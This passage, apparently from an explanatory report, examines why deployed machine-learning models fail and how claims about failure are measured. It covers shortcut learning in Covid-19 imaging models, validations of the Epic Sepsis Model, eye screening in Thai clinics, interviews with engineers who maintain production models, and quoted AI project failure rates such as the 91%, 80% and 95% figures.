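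Part of the difference between the hospitals came from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The third network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either of the others, so training on two hospitals may have helped a little. A buyer who relied on the 0.931 would still have been misled.

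Some shortcuts would pass even a test at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show the tube. A network that learns to detect tubes will score well wherever doctors use them. But in an emergency department it could miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

### Covid-19 imaging models

The same problem came back on a much larger scale in 2020, when researchers rushed to build models to detect Covid-19 in X-rays and CT scans. They often took the Covid-19 images from one collection and the comparison images from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes this as close to the worst possible arrangement because it gives a model so many shortcuts to learn. One popular set of comparison images came from children aged one to five, so a model could score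 well just by telling children from adults.

A systematic review covered papers and preprints released between 1 January and 3 October 2020. The reviewers read 320 in full and excluded all but 62, mostly because the others did not document their methods well enough. They judged none of the 62 models to be of potential clinical use. Of the 62 papers, 55 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, 48 tested the model only on data from the same source as the training data, and 16 used images of small children.

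The reviewers who arrived at zero out of 62 were judging the papers and did not run the models in hospitals. A few of the models might have worked, but hospitals had no good way to find out which. Models sometimes did badly when researchers tested them on new data. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites a CT model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset. Testing on outside data can still overstate how well a model works, because the same shortcut may work in both datasets.

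### The Epic Sepsis Model

Few of the Covid-19 models were used in patient care, but the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when outsiders first checked it. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which sells the electronic records that many hospitals use, built the model to calculate a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes from the data in the record. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

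In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they called the first independent validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. The study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of sepsis cases.

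### How many alerts were right

The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and raised no alert in 83% of hospitalizations without sepsis (its specificity). A nurse who receives an alert needs to know the chance that the patient has sepsis. As with the spam filter, that also depends on how common the cases are. In Michigan, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalizations, or 6.6%, involved sepsis.

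Correct alerts: 0.33 × 2,552 ≈ 842

False alerts: 0.17 × 35,903 ≈ 6,104

Share correct: 842 / (842 + 6,104) ≈ 12%

This agrees with the 12% that the researchers reported, and it means that staff had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. The journal first printed this number as 15 and corrected it in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021). The calculation counts each hospitalization once, so it assumes that staff respond only to a patient's first alert.

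If the model had detected every case of sepsis with the same specificity, about 70% of its alerts would still have been wrong. On a ward where 20% of patients had sepsis, about a third of the actual model's alerts would be correct if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

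A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more cases, as Epic acknowledged, and the model already missed two-thirds of them at the low threshold. The choice of threshold also does not explain the AUC of 0.63, which depends only on how the model ranks patients.

Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers had criticized it for catching only 7% of patients with sepsis whom a clinician missed. These seem to be the same result, since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Finding those 183 patients would have meant responding to alerts in about 6,900 hospitalizations, or 38 for each patient found. Neither side's figures are enough to determine whether that is worthwhile, which depends on how long each check takes and how much the earlier treatment helps.

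### Sepsis that doctors had already noticed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why Epic's own figure was so much higher. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh's team used a clinical definition and ignored the model's scores after a clinician had intervened. He thought Epic had chosen a definition of little use to hospitals or patients, not that it had made an error in its analysis.

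So the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures has at least two causes, a new hospital and a stricter test, and distribution shift explains only part of it.

The first version of the model also used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the score goes up, and the alert then gives her no new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss in a later test that used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or medical tests. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found a median lead time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

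Like the chest tube, this shortcut is based on treatment. Doctors everywhere treat patients they suspect of having sepsis, so the shortcut can work in any hospital and make a model look good there. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure. To know whether a warning is useful, a hospital has to ask what its doctors knew when the warning arrived.

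### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022, trained using the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis. Customers can retrain it on their own patients' records before they switch it on. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had all retrained it. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases.

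| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Threshold needed (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The first version, running on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. It kept most of its advantage, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders.

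Prevalence still matters a good deal. MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could also get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

The figures may be somewhat generous. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count result, which removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Doctors also saw the alerts, which could prompt them to order the cultures and antibiotics that the definition of sepsis relies on. A patient could therefore count as a sepsis case partly because of the alert. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals installed the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure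 whether fewer patients died.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model without showing clinicians the results, so its alerts could not change what doctors did. For over five months in 2024, it scored patients in 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.89. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of cases, and about 11% of its alerts were correct. That share was roughly the same as in Michigan in 2021, but the model missed far fewer cases. The researchers detected no drift during the study.

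The AUC of 0.89 overstates how well the model would perform on a ward, because two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home, and most of those people are easy to tell from a patient with sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75. Doctors often order a lactic acid test when they suspect sepsis. When the researchers used only scores from before the first such test, the AUC was also 0.75, although a measure that combines precision and recall improved. Excluding scores from after the first order for cultures or antibiotics made no difference.

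The definition of sepsis also changed the results. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases, and the definition behind US hospital quality reports gave 2,366. Under the second definition, the AUC rose to 0.94, but the share of correct alerts at a comparable threshold fell to about 7%. Two hospitals using different definitions could therefore correctly report quite different figures for the same model.

Improved models also take time to reach users. Wong and colleagues report that by August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were running the second version, while more than 100 organisations still had the first. They also note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. A nurse with a low opinion of sepsis alerts in 2026 could therefore be accurately judging a model from 2018.

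### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and regular photographs of the eye let doctors catch the damage before it threatens sight. Thailand had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses in local clinics took the photographs and emailed them in batches to a specialist. If an eye looked normal to the nurse, the specialist's answer usually came a week or two later.

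Google had a deep-learning system that could grade a photograph while the patient waited. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes how the company worked with the Thai Ministry of Public Health to study the system in clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses across eleven clinics.

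The developers had trained the system on high-quality images and designed it to reject any photograph below a set standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the research by Beede and colleagues, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinic then told the patient to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Some nurses saw no sign of disease in a rejected picture and thought the trip was unnecessary. They retook photographs or tried to edit them until the system would accept them, which sometimes only wasted time.

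Clinics also had to send the photographs over the internet for grading. The connection was slow in several clinics, and one nurse said staff had managed only 10 patients in the first two hours, with people waiting since six in the morning.

The system was doing what its designers wanted, so none of this was brittleness in the usual sense. Refusing to grade a dark photograph is much safer than guessing, because a wrong guess would be a silent failure. But patients whose images are rejected get no result, and accuracy figures that cover only the accepted images leave them out. If a system rejects 21% of patients' images and is right about 95% of the rest, only 75% of patients get a correct result (0.79 × 0.95).

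Several nurses had found that doctors dismissed their assessments, and they hoped the system's results would back them up. Others wanted to use the system to get better at reading the images themselves.

### Accuracy in routine eye screening

The interviews took place alongside a prospective study of the system's accuracy, which enrolled patients first and collected results as they came in. This seems to be the study that Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the system gave real-time results for 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme. The study judged the system's accuracy against the diagnoses of a panel of retina specialists.

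The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of cases, while the regional specialists who read the same photographs caught 84.8%. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

This is a good result in ordinary clinics with ordinary patients. However, a specialist checked every image as a safeguard, and the study had no comparison group of patients screened in the old way, so it gives no direct evidence on how the system would do unchecked or whether fewer people went blind.

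The two Thai studies are compatible, since the system read photographs about as well as specialists did, but the clinics struggled to produce photographs it would accept. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports both findings and gives the share of rejected images as 8% to 39%. A nurse who had spent the morning retaking pictures could reasonably call the system unreliable, even though a researcher could reasonably disagree based on the accuracy figures.

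Eye screening has a decent record elsewhere. Retinal Physician describes the 2018 trial that led the US Food and Drug Administration to clear such a system for the first time. Among 900 primary care patients, the system detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly passed 90.7% of the rest. Another system, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020 with a sensitivity of 95.5%. Researchers later evaluated it on 30,000 consecutive patients at three UK screening centres.

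Some clinics still struggle to get usable photographs. MDedge reports on a later study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care sites could not be graded, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. Medical assistants took the pictures at the primary care sites, while the specialty clinics had a photographer trained in eye imaging.

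## Engineers who keep models running

The hospitals with sepsis alerts bought their model from a vendor. Many companies build their own and employ engineers to keep them working, who routinely deal with failures. In this section, "practitioners" means machine-learning engineers and the data scientists and other technical staff who work with them. Most of their models are specialised ones that choose adverts, recommend products or flag suspicious payments.

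### Eighteen interviews

The fullest account of this work is *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in production, meaning models that a company's users or customers already depend on. The video interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and took place during the 2021–22 academic year. A third of the engineers worked at companies with fewer than 100 employees, and another third at companies with 1,000 or more. Their products included driverless cars, banking software and a customer-service chatbot.

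Software retrained many of the models on a schedule, but engineers still decided whether to release each new version, investigated alerts and patched mistakes by hand. The researchers had expected software to do most of the work once a model was in production.

The researchers found the first six engineers through their own professional contacts. They also wanted to design better debugging and monitoring tools, so they asked directly about bugs. Interviews like these are good for learning what goes wrong and how people respond, but they can't show how often a typical model fails.

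### Releasing a model in stages

The paper's title adapts a remark by an engineer at a large cloud computing company. The company puts a new model on test machines, then on two successively larger groups of machines, and then releases it to all users. Ten of the 18 engineers described staged releases of some kind. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, gives 1% of user traffic as an example of a first stage. One engineer said the whole sequence could take several months.

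Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose a website has a million visitors and 5% of them subscribe. A 1% release reaches 10,000 visitors, and the margin of error on their subscription rate is about 0.4 percentage points either way. That is enough to catch a model that cuts the rate to 4%, but not one that cuts it to 4.8%. Engineers need a larger group or more time to detect the smaller drop.

One company that makes website-building software releases a new model to everyone only if a significantly larger share of people subscribe. This tests what the company wants from the model, which a score on labelled examples may not reflect. A staged release can also expose underspecification.

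Many of these engineers keep changing their test data, unlike the researchers who kept reusing the ImageNet pictures. At a small language-processing company, every failed prediction goes into a queue that three people work through once a week. Analysts then collect more examples like the failures, and the team adds them to the test data for the next model. This keeps the test closer to real use, although it can only include kinds of failure that somebody has noticed.

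### On call

Six of the engineers described on-call shifts, usually one or two weeks long, during which one person is responsible for a model. That person opens a ticket for each complaint or breakdown and afterwards writes up what went wrong and how the team fixed it. Ordinary software teams do this too, so on-call shifts alone do not show that machine learning is unusually fragile.

Engineers set automatic checks on a model's inputs and outputs that raise an alert when, for example, too many values are missing. The cloud computing engineer said that nobody knows where to set the thresholds. False alarms increase with the number of checks. If a team runs 200 checks a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the person on call can expect 28 false alarms in a two-week shift. Loosening the thresholds until each check has a 0.1% chance would cut that to about three, but the checks would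 then miss smaller faults or catch them later.

An engineer who worked on recommendations at a large company admitted to ignoring most alerts and guessed that 90% of them "aren't immediate". The engineer added that somebody still has to acknowledge them, but could remember only one time in years when an alert had meant getting up in the middle of the night to fix something.

Engineers need practice to know which alerts matter. At a large advertising company, new engineers "freak out" during their first two shifts, so they begin by shadowing a colleague. The company was also working on a second model to filter alerts based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. That would save time, but if engineers have been wrongly ignoring some kind of alert, the second model will learn to hide it.

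### Rules written by hand

The language-processing company had a model that picks out names in text. It kept making mistakes with the name of Egypt's president, which people spell in many different ways. To correct the model itself, the team would have had to relabel the training data and retrain the model. An engineer instead added a rule that recognises any text similar enough to the president's name.

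When a customer asked about a business's opening hours, the language model behind the customer-service chatbot might suggest "9 am" without having any information about the hours. The engineers added a filter that blocks suggested replies containing a time. They also posed as abusive customers in a test environment to find out whether the model would swear back.

Such rules are quick to write but hard to remove. The recommendations engineer said removing old filters was too risky even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might have come to depend on them. Several teams also keep an older or simpler model ready in case the current one breaks.

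### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers have another reason to prefer a rule to retraining: retraining can disturb parts of a model that already work. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, all at Google, summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

A small example shows how it happens. Suppose a model estimates a quantity, with mean 0 and variance 1, from two imperfect readings of it. The errors in the readings are independent and have variances v₁ and v₂. Training to minimise the average squared error gives the first reading the weight

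w₁ = (1/v₁) / (1 + 1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The formula for w₂ is the same with 1/v₂ on top. If both variances are 1, each reading gets a weight of 1/3. If somebody then cuts the first reading's error variance to 0.25, retraining changes the weights to 4/6 and 1/6. The model now relies half as much on the second reading, even though that reading hasn't changed.

The engineers may also have to change their alerts. A fault that shifted the second reading by 3 units used to move the estimate by 1 unit, and now moves it by half a unit. An alert whose threshold was sensible before the improvement will now go off too easily. Production models can have many inputs, and a change to any of them can alter the weights of the rest.

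Correcting an input can even make a model's predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input. For example, if a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, a model trained on its readings will learn to allow for the error. When another team fixes the thermometer, the model's predictions become wrong, although its own engineers have changed nothing.

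Sculley and colleagues use "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and create work later. They argue that a machine-learning system is fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. In a mature system, they write, machine learning may be at most 5% of the code, with the rest moving data in and out of it. They were arguing from experience at Google and measured none of these costs. The engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed about six years later described much the same problems at other companies, but some had picked up the Google paper's vocabulary, so the two accounts are not completely independent.

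### Silent failures in practice

A manager on a driverless-car project told Shankar and colleagues about a bug in which somebody had swapped two variables in the training code. The model still reached high accuracy, and the team found the mistake only because a colleague happened to notice it while reading the code. At another company, half the values in one part of the input data were missing for a long time. After enough bugs like these, six of the engineers developed what the researchers call a sense of paranoia when checking a model.

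Late labels make silent failures harder to find. An engineer at a small finance company waits at least two weeks to learn whether the models' predictions were right, so a fault may go undetected for two weeks. Another company pays freelancers to label about 20 examples by hand every day. That gives about 140 labels a week, and if the model is about 90% accurate, the weekly margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The labels would reveal a large, sudden drop in accuracy, but a slow decline could go unnoticed for weeks.

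For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people at six organisations, mostly in banking, financial technology and online shopping. Faulty data was the most common problem, coming up in six of the seven groups. One team discovered after a few months that a filter in its own software had been dropping a quarter of its data. Another spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting at the point where data entered the system.

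In both cases the company's own software had altered the data on its way to the model, and the world outside had not changed. Engineers can fix a fault like this completely once they find it. Retraining would not fix it, and a better model would have received the same damaged data.

Engineers also struggle to tell a fault from a normal change. Sales rise before a holiday and fall after it, so an alert about a change in sales figures may be a false alarm. Many teams ask a business analyst whether something in the market explains the change. One team reduced its false alarms by looking for several signs at once, such as more missing values together with a shift in the model's predictions.

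Retraining can itself hurt a model's performance. One participant described a temporary event that affected the training data. The retrained model adapted to the event, and its performance fell when the event ended. A company that retrains automatically on the latest data risks this every time something unusual happens.

Acting on a model's prediction sometimes makes it impossible to check whether the prediction was right. If a system blocks a payment as fraudulent, nobody sees whether the customer would have paid honestly. One team has its model make predictions for a small share of traffic without acting on them, then compares the predictions with what happens. Other teams said regulations or the risk of losses prevented them from doing the same.

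Engineers learn of many failures because somebody complains. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," said one participant in a study by Leest and colleagues. The researchers did not check participants' accounts against dashboards or incident records. Any study based on such accounts will also miss failures that nobody discovered.

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Of these, 70% had encountered problems with a system in production, and about 40% said that finding and fixing a problem usually took three days or more. Of the problems they described, 38% concerned the quality of the model's outputs. About as many concerned the computing around the model, with 25% about slow responses and 14% about infrastructure, such as servers that could not handle peak demand.

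About three-quarters of the respondents who monitored their systems had encountered problems, compared with a little under half of those who did not. People who don't monitor may be missing failures, or they may run simpler systems that need less watching. Only about 20 respondents did not monitor their systems, so the difference is weak evidence for either explanation. The sample was also unusual, since just over a third of respondents lived in Pakistan and more than half had three years' experience or less.

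### Whether 91% of models degrade

Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time* presents a much-repeated statistic as a finding about machine-learning models in general. Fiddler AI sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in the claim. The figure comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), who simulated deployment using historical data in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*.

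They used four standard kinds of model: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They trained each on 32 datasets, making 128 combinations. Fifteen of the datasets recorded flight delays at American airports, 11 recorded share prices, four recorded waits at hospital clinics, and two recorded the weather in Basel. For each trial, the researchers picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They measured the change in error as

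E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predictions and the true values. If E is 1, the model is as accurate as when it was new, and if E is 2, its MSE has doubled.

Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the combinations, or about 116. They do not state how far E had to rise for a combination to count as degraded. Elsewhere they treat a model as accurate while E stays below 2, but they do not say whether they used this limit to get the 91%.

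The cut-off matters a great deal. All the models started with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9, where R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model explains:

R² = 1 − MSE / variance of the true values

If the variance stays the same, doubling the mean squared error lowers a model's score from 0.9 to 0.8, which many users could accept, or from 0.7 to 0.4, which is much more serious. A 5% increase in the error would lower a score from 0.8 to 0.79, and hardly anyone would notice. The 91% could include many declines this small.

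Flight delays and share prices make up 26 of the 32 datasets. Airports in the same country have the same storms and holidays, and share prices rise and fall together, so the 128 results are far from independent. Some of the failures may also have a simple cause. A random forest predicts by averaging answers from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price higher than any in that data. If the price keeps rising, the model's error will grow until somebody retrains it.

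The 91% figure describes what happened to certain models when nobody retrained them. The study did not include language models or image classifiers. The engineers in the 2021–22 interviews did retrain their models, at intervals that ranged from an hour to a few months. One company retrained every day, partly so that its model was never more than a day out of date. One engineer said that the team had chosen its schedule "finger to the wind".

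Vela and colleagues' more useful result is how much the models differed. On the same weather data, a linear regression stayed accurate for years, while a neural network did well for about a year and then got much worse. A model that nobody retrains performs the same calculation on its 400th day as on its first, so its expected error can rise only if the data have changed in some way. The change may be too small to see on a chart, and some models are much more sensitive to it than others. The researchers therefore go too far in concluding that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data.

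An engineer can use that result, but not the headline percentage, to choose a model that ages slowly or to decide how often to retrain it.

### Models that earn their keep

A model that needs constant repair can still be useful. The engineer at the website-building company said that some of its models had been running for six or seven years. The company releases changes only when they bring in more subscribers, so it apparently has some evidence that the models are useful. Customers also always use a model together with its filters, its backup version and an engineer on call, and the whole system can be dependable even if the model alone is not.

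None of these studies compared a model's earnings with the cost of maintaining it. The 2021–22 interviews also covered only people with models in production, so they provide little evidence about models that companies tried and abandoned. The researchers call the popular claim that 90% of models never reach production misguided, because engineers try out many versions and keep the best. The interviews are good evidence that models of this kind needed people to keep them running at the time, but the researchers did not ask the engineers what they expected of future systems.

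### Products built on language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after these interviews ended. Many companies have since built products on large language models rented from a supplier, so their engineers may be unable to see the training data or repair the model themselves.

Some of the people Naveed and colleagues surveyed worked on such products. One blamed poor answers partly on unreliable outside services. Another said a language model gave inconsistent responses because it did not properly follow its instructions. Participants often monitored these systems by hand because they could not find suitable automatic tools. A check for missing values is easy to automate, but one participant pointed out that good answers differ between subject areas, so a general-purpose check does not work. These few comments come from people using models from 2025 or earlier and do not show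 how common the problems are today.

A supplier can also change a rented model while people are building on it. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that a study of OpenAI's GPT-4 led to headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, thought this was probably an oversimplification. GPT-4 also seemed to have improved slightly on a visual reasoning problem.

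An update that makes a model better on average can still cause failures for a company that has worded its instructions to suit the old version, as with the repaired thermometer. The company's engineers can save the questions the model has got wrong and rerun them whenever the supplier changes something. They can also keep using hand-written filters. The chatbot team's filter for opening times checks only the reply, so it would work with any language model.

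## What the quoted failure rates of AI projects measure

People who doubt that AI works often quote a percentage of projects that fail, usually between 80% and 95%. Most of these figures come from managers and executives, who know whether a project went ahead but may never look at a model's errors. The figures therefore may not show how often models fail, which the engineers' interviews could not show either. In this section, "practitioners" means the data scientists and engineers who build the models.

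### Three ways to fail

An AI project can fail because the model's outputs are wrong too often for the job. It can also fail because the model works but nobody uses it, or because people use it but the company earns nothing from it. Only the first kind of failure is direct evidence about how reliable models are now.

Suppose a company starts 100 projects and drops 50 before release because of cost or a change of plan. Of the 50 models it releases, 10 break, staff ignore 15, 10 are used daily without affecting profits, and 15 make money. The company can truthfully report a failure rate of 85%, although only 10 models broke. Another company could report the same rate with 60 broken models.

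### Models that never reach production

Two commonly quoted claims are that 90% of machine-learning models never reach production and that 85% of machine-learning projects fail to deliver value. Shankar and colleagues describe both as anecdotal, so they may not come from a survey, and there may be no way to find out which companies they cover. INFORMS's *Turning Setbacks into Success* (2024) nevertheless presents a similar figure, 87% of projects, as fact.

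Shankar and colleagues reasonably object to the 90% figure on the grounds that engineers try many versions and keep the best. For example, a team that trains 20 versions of a fraud detector and releases the best two has discarded 90% of its models, but its project has succeeded. A manager on a driverless-car project told the researchers that the rate of experimentation was the most important performance measure. A team that experiments quickly will probably discard more models than a slower team, and may end up with a better product.

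The objection is enough to dismiss the 90% figure for models, but it is much weaker against the 85% figure for projects, because a project that delivers nothing is a loss even if the team learned something. A manager at a bank thought many projects fail because teams show their bosses accuracy scores instead of the business measures that everyone else has to meet. That would lead to the third outcome, a model that scores well on its own test but earns nothing.

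### RAND and the 80%

In 2024 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a report that journalists often cite for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail. RAND was repeating other people's estimates, and its original sentence, quoted in *AI Apocalypse*, begins "By some estimates". Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* attributes the figure to RAND's own research. It also gives the rate as twice that of technology startups without AI, whereas RAND's comparison was with corporate IT projects without AI.

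RAND's own research consisted of interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience of building AI or machine-learning models. The researchers wanted to know why projects fall short. Like the earlier interviews with engineers, these could not produce a failure rate.

The researchers identified five root causes. One is that people in the business misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem they want solved, so a model can do exactly what its developers intended and still be useless. Another is that the organisation lacks the data it needs, which could lead to an unreliable model or no model at all. Engineers may find their managers' mistakes easier to see than their own, so their account of the causes is probably somewhat one-sided.

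If 80% is twice the failure rate of ordinary IT projects, about 40% of those projects fail. A good base rate would be very useful. ITPro's account of the report notes that IT projects also fail because of poor execution, trouble with how users interact with the results, and high expectations. AI projects presumably have all of these problems too, and failures from these causes reveal little about machine learning. But the 40% is only as reliable as the estimates behind the 80%, and there seems to be no sound independent figure to replace it. A fair comparison would also need one definition of failure for both kinds of project.

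### The 95% of pilots

The highest of the popular figures comes from MIT's NANDA project. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Between January and June 2025 they interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives.

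The table below shows the share of organisations that reached each stage with two kinds of tool. Its last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Kind of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

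The 95% covers every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row. It includes the 40% that never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40% that investigated one but never ran a pilot. Among the organisations that did run a pilot, one in four succeeded. On these numbers, the failure rate in "95% of pilots fail" should be 75% for task-specific tools and about 20% for general-purpose tools.

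Challapally and colleagues contributed to the confusion by writing in their summary that just 5% of pilots are extracting millions in value. Fortune (2025) used yet another criterion, reporting that about 5% of pilot programmes achieve rapid revenue acceleration.

The report also defines success in two ways. In the table, a tool succeeded if users or executives had said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. The appendix instead requires deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance indicators, with financial return measured six months after the pilot. Large companies took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation, so some of their projects could have counted as failures while still on schedule. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems.

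The numbers are also small. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, about ten had piloted a task-specific tool and two or three had succeeded. Even in a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 16%, and this sample was not random, since it consisted of organisations willing to talk about their AI projects.

Another pair of figures is hard to reconcile with the 5%. Challapally and colleagues say that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built in-house. Any mix of the two would give an overall rate of at least 33%. "Deployment" may be an easier standard to meet than "successfully implemented". A table in the report also labels nearly the same numbers as shares of all deployments, which would make them a different quantity.

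The interviews are more informative than the headline. In an example of the second outcome, a corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it until she got what she wanted. The firm's tool may have worked as designed, but it was still a poor purchase. In an example of the third, a procurement executive asked how he could justify a tool that made his team faster but did not directly raise revenue or cut costs.

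Some complaints do concern reliability. When asked what stopped pilots from growing, people rated the quality of the model's output second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. The lawyer would not trust ChatGPT with high-stakes contracts because it repeated the same mistakes. But nobody measured how often the tools were wrong.

Challapally and colleagues conclude that companies need tools that remember and learn from feedback. NANDA builds infrastructure for agents, and the report presents it as part of the solution, so the project stands to benefit if companies accept that conclusion.

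### Abandoned trials

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) draws on a larger survey with a clearer question. S&P Global asked respondents what percentage of their organisation's AI projects in proof of concept, an early trial of whether an idea works, ended before production. The average answer was 46%. The share of companies that abandoned most of their projects rose to 42%, from 17% a year earlier.

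The 42% comes from a survey that S&P Global ran in October and November 2024. The 1,006 respondents were mid-level and senior IT and business staff in North America and Europe, describing projects that used models from 2024 or earlier. Johnston (2025) published the result on 13 January 2025 in *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*. Lazzaro (2025), in *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail*, wrongly gives it as a figure for "so far this year".

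Companies run a proof of concept to decide whether to continue, so some of these cancellations are an intended result of the trial. The abandonment rate can also rise while more projects succeed. Suppose a company tries 10 ideas one year and abandons 2, then tries 50 the next year and abandons 23. Its abandonment rate rises from 20% to 46%, but it puts 27 projects into production instead of 8. Something like this may have happened, because the share of AI-investing organisations with generative AI in production rose from 41% to 60% between the two surveys.

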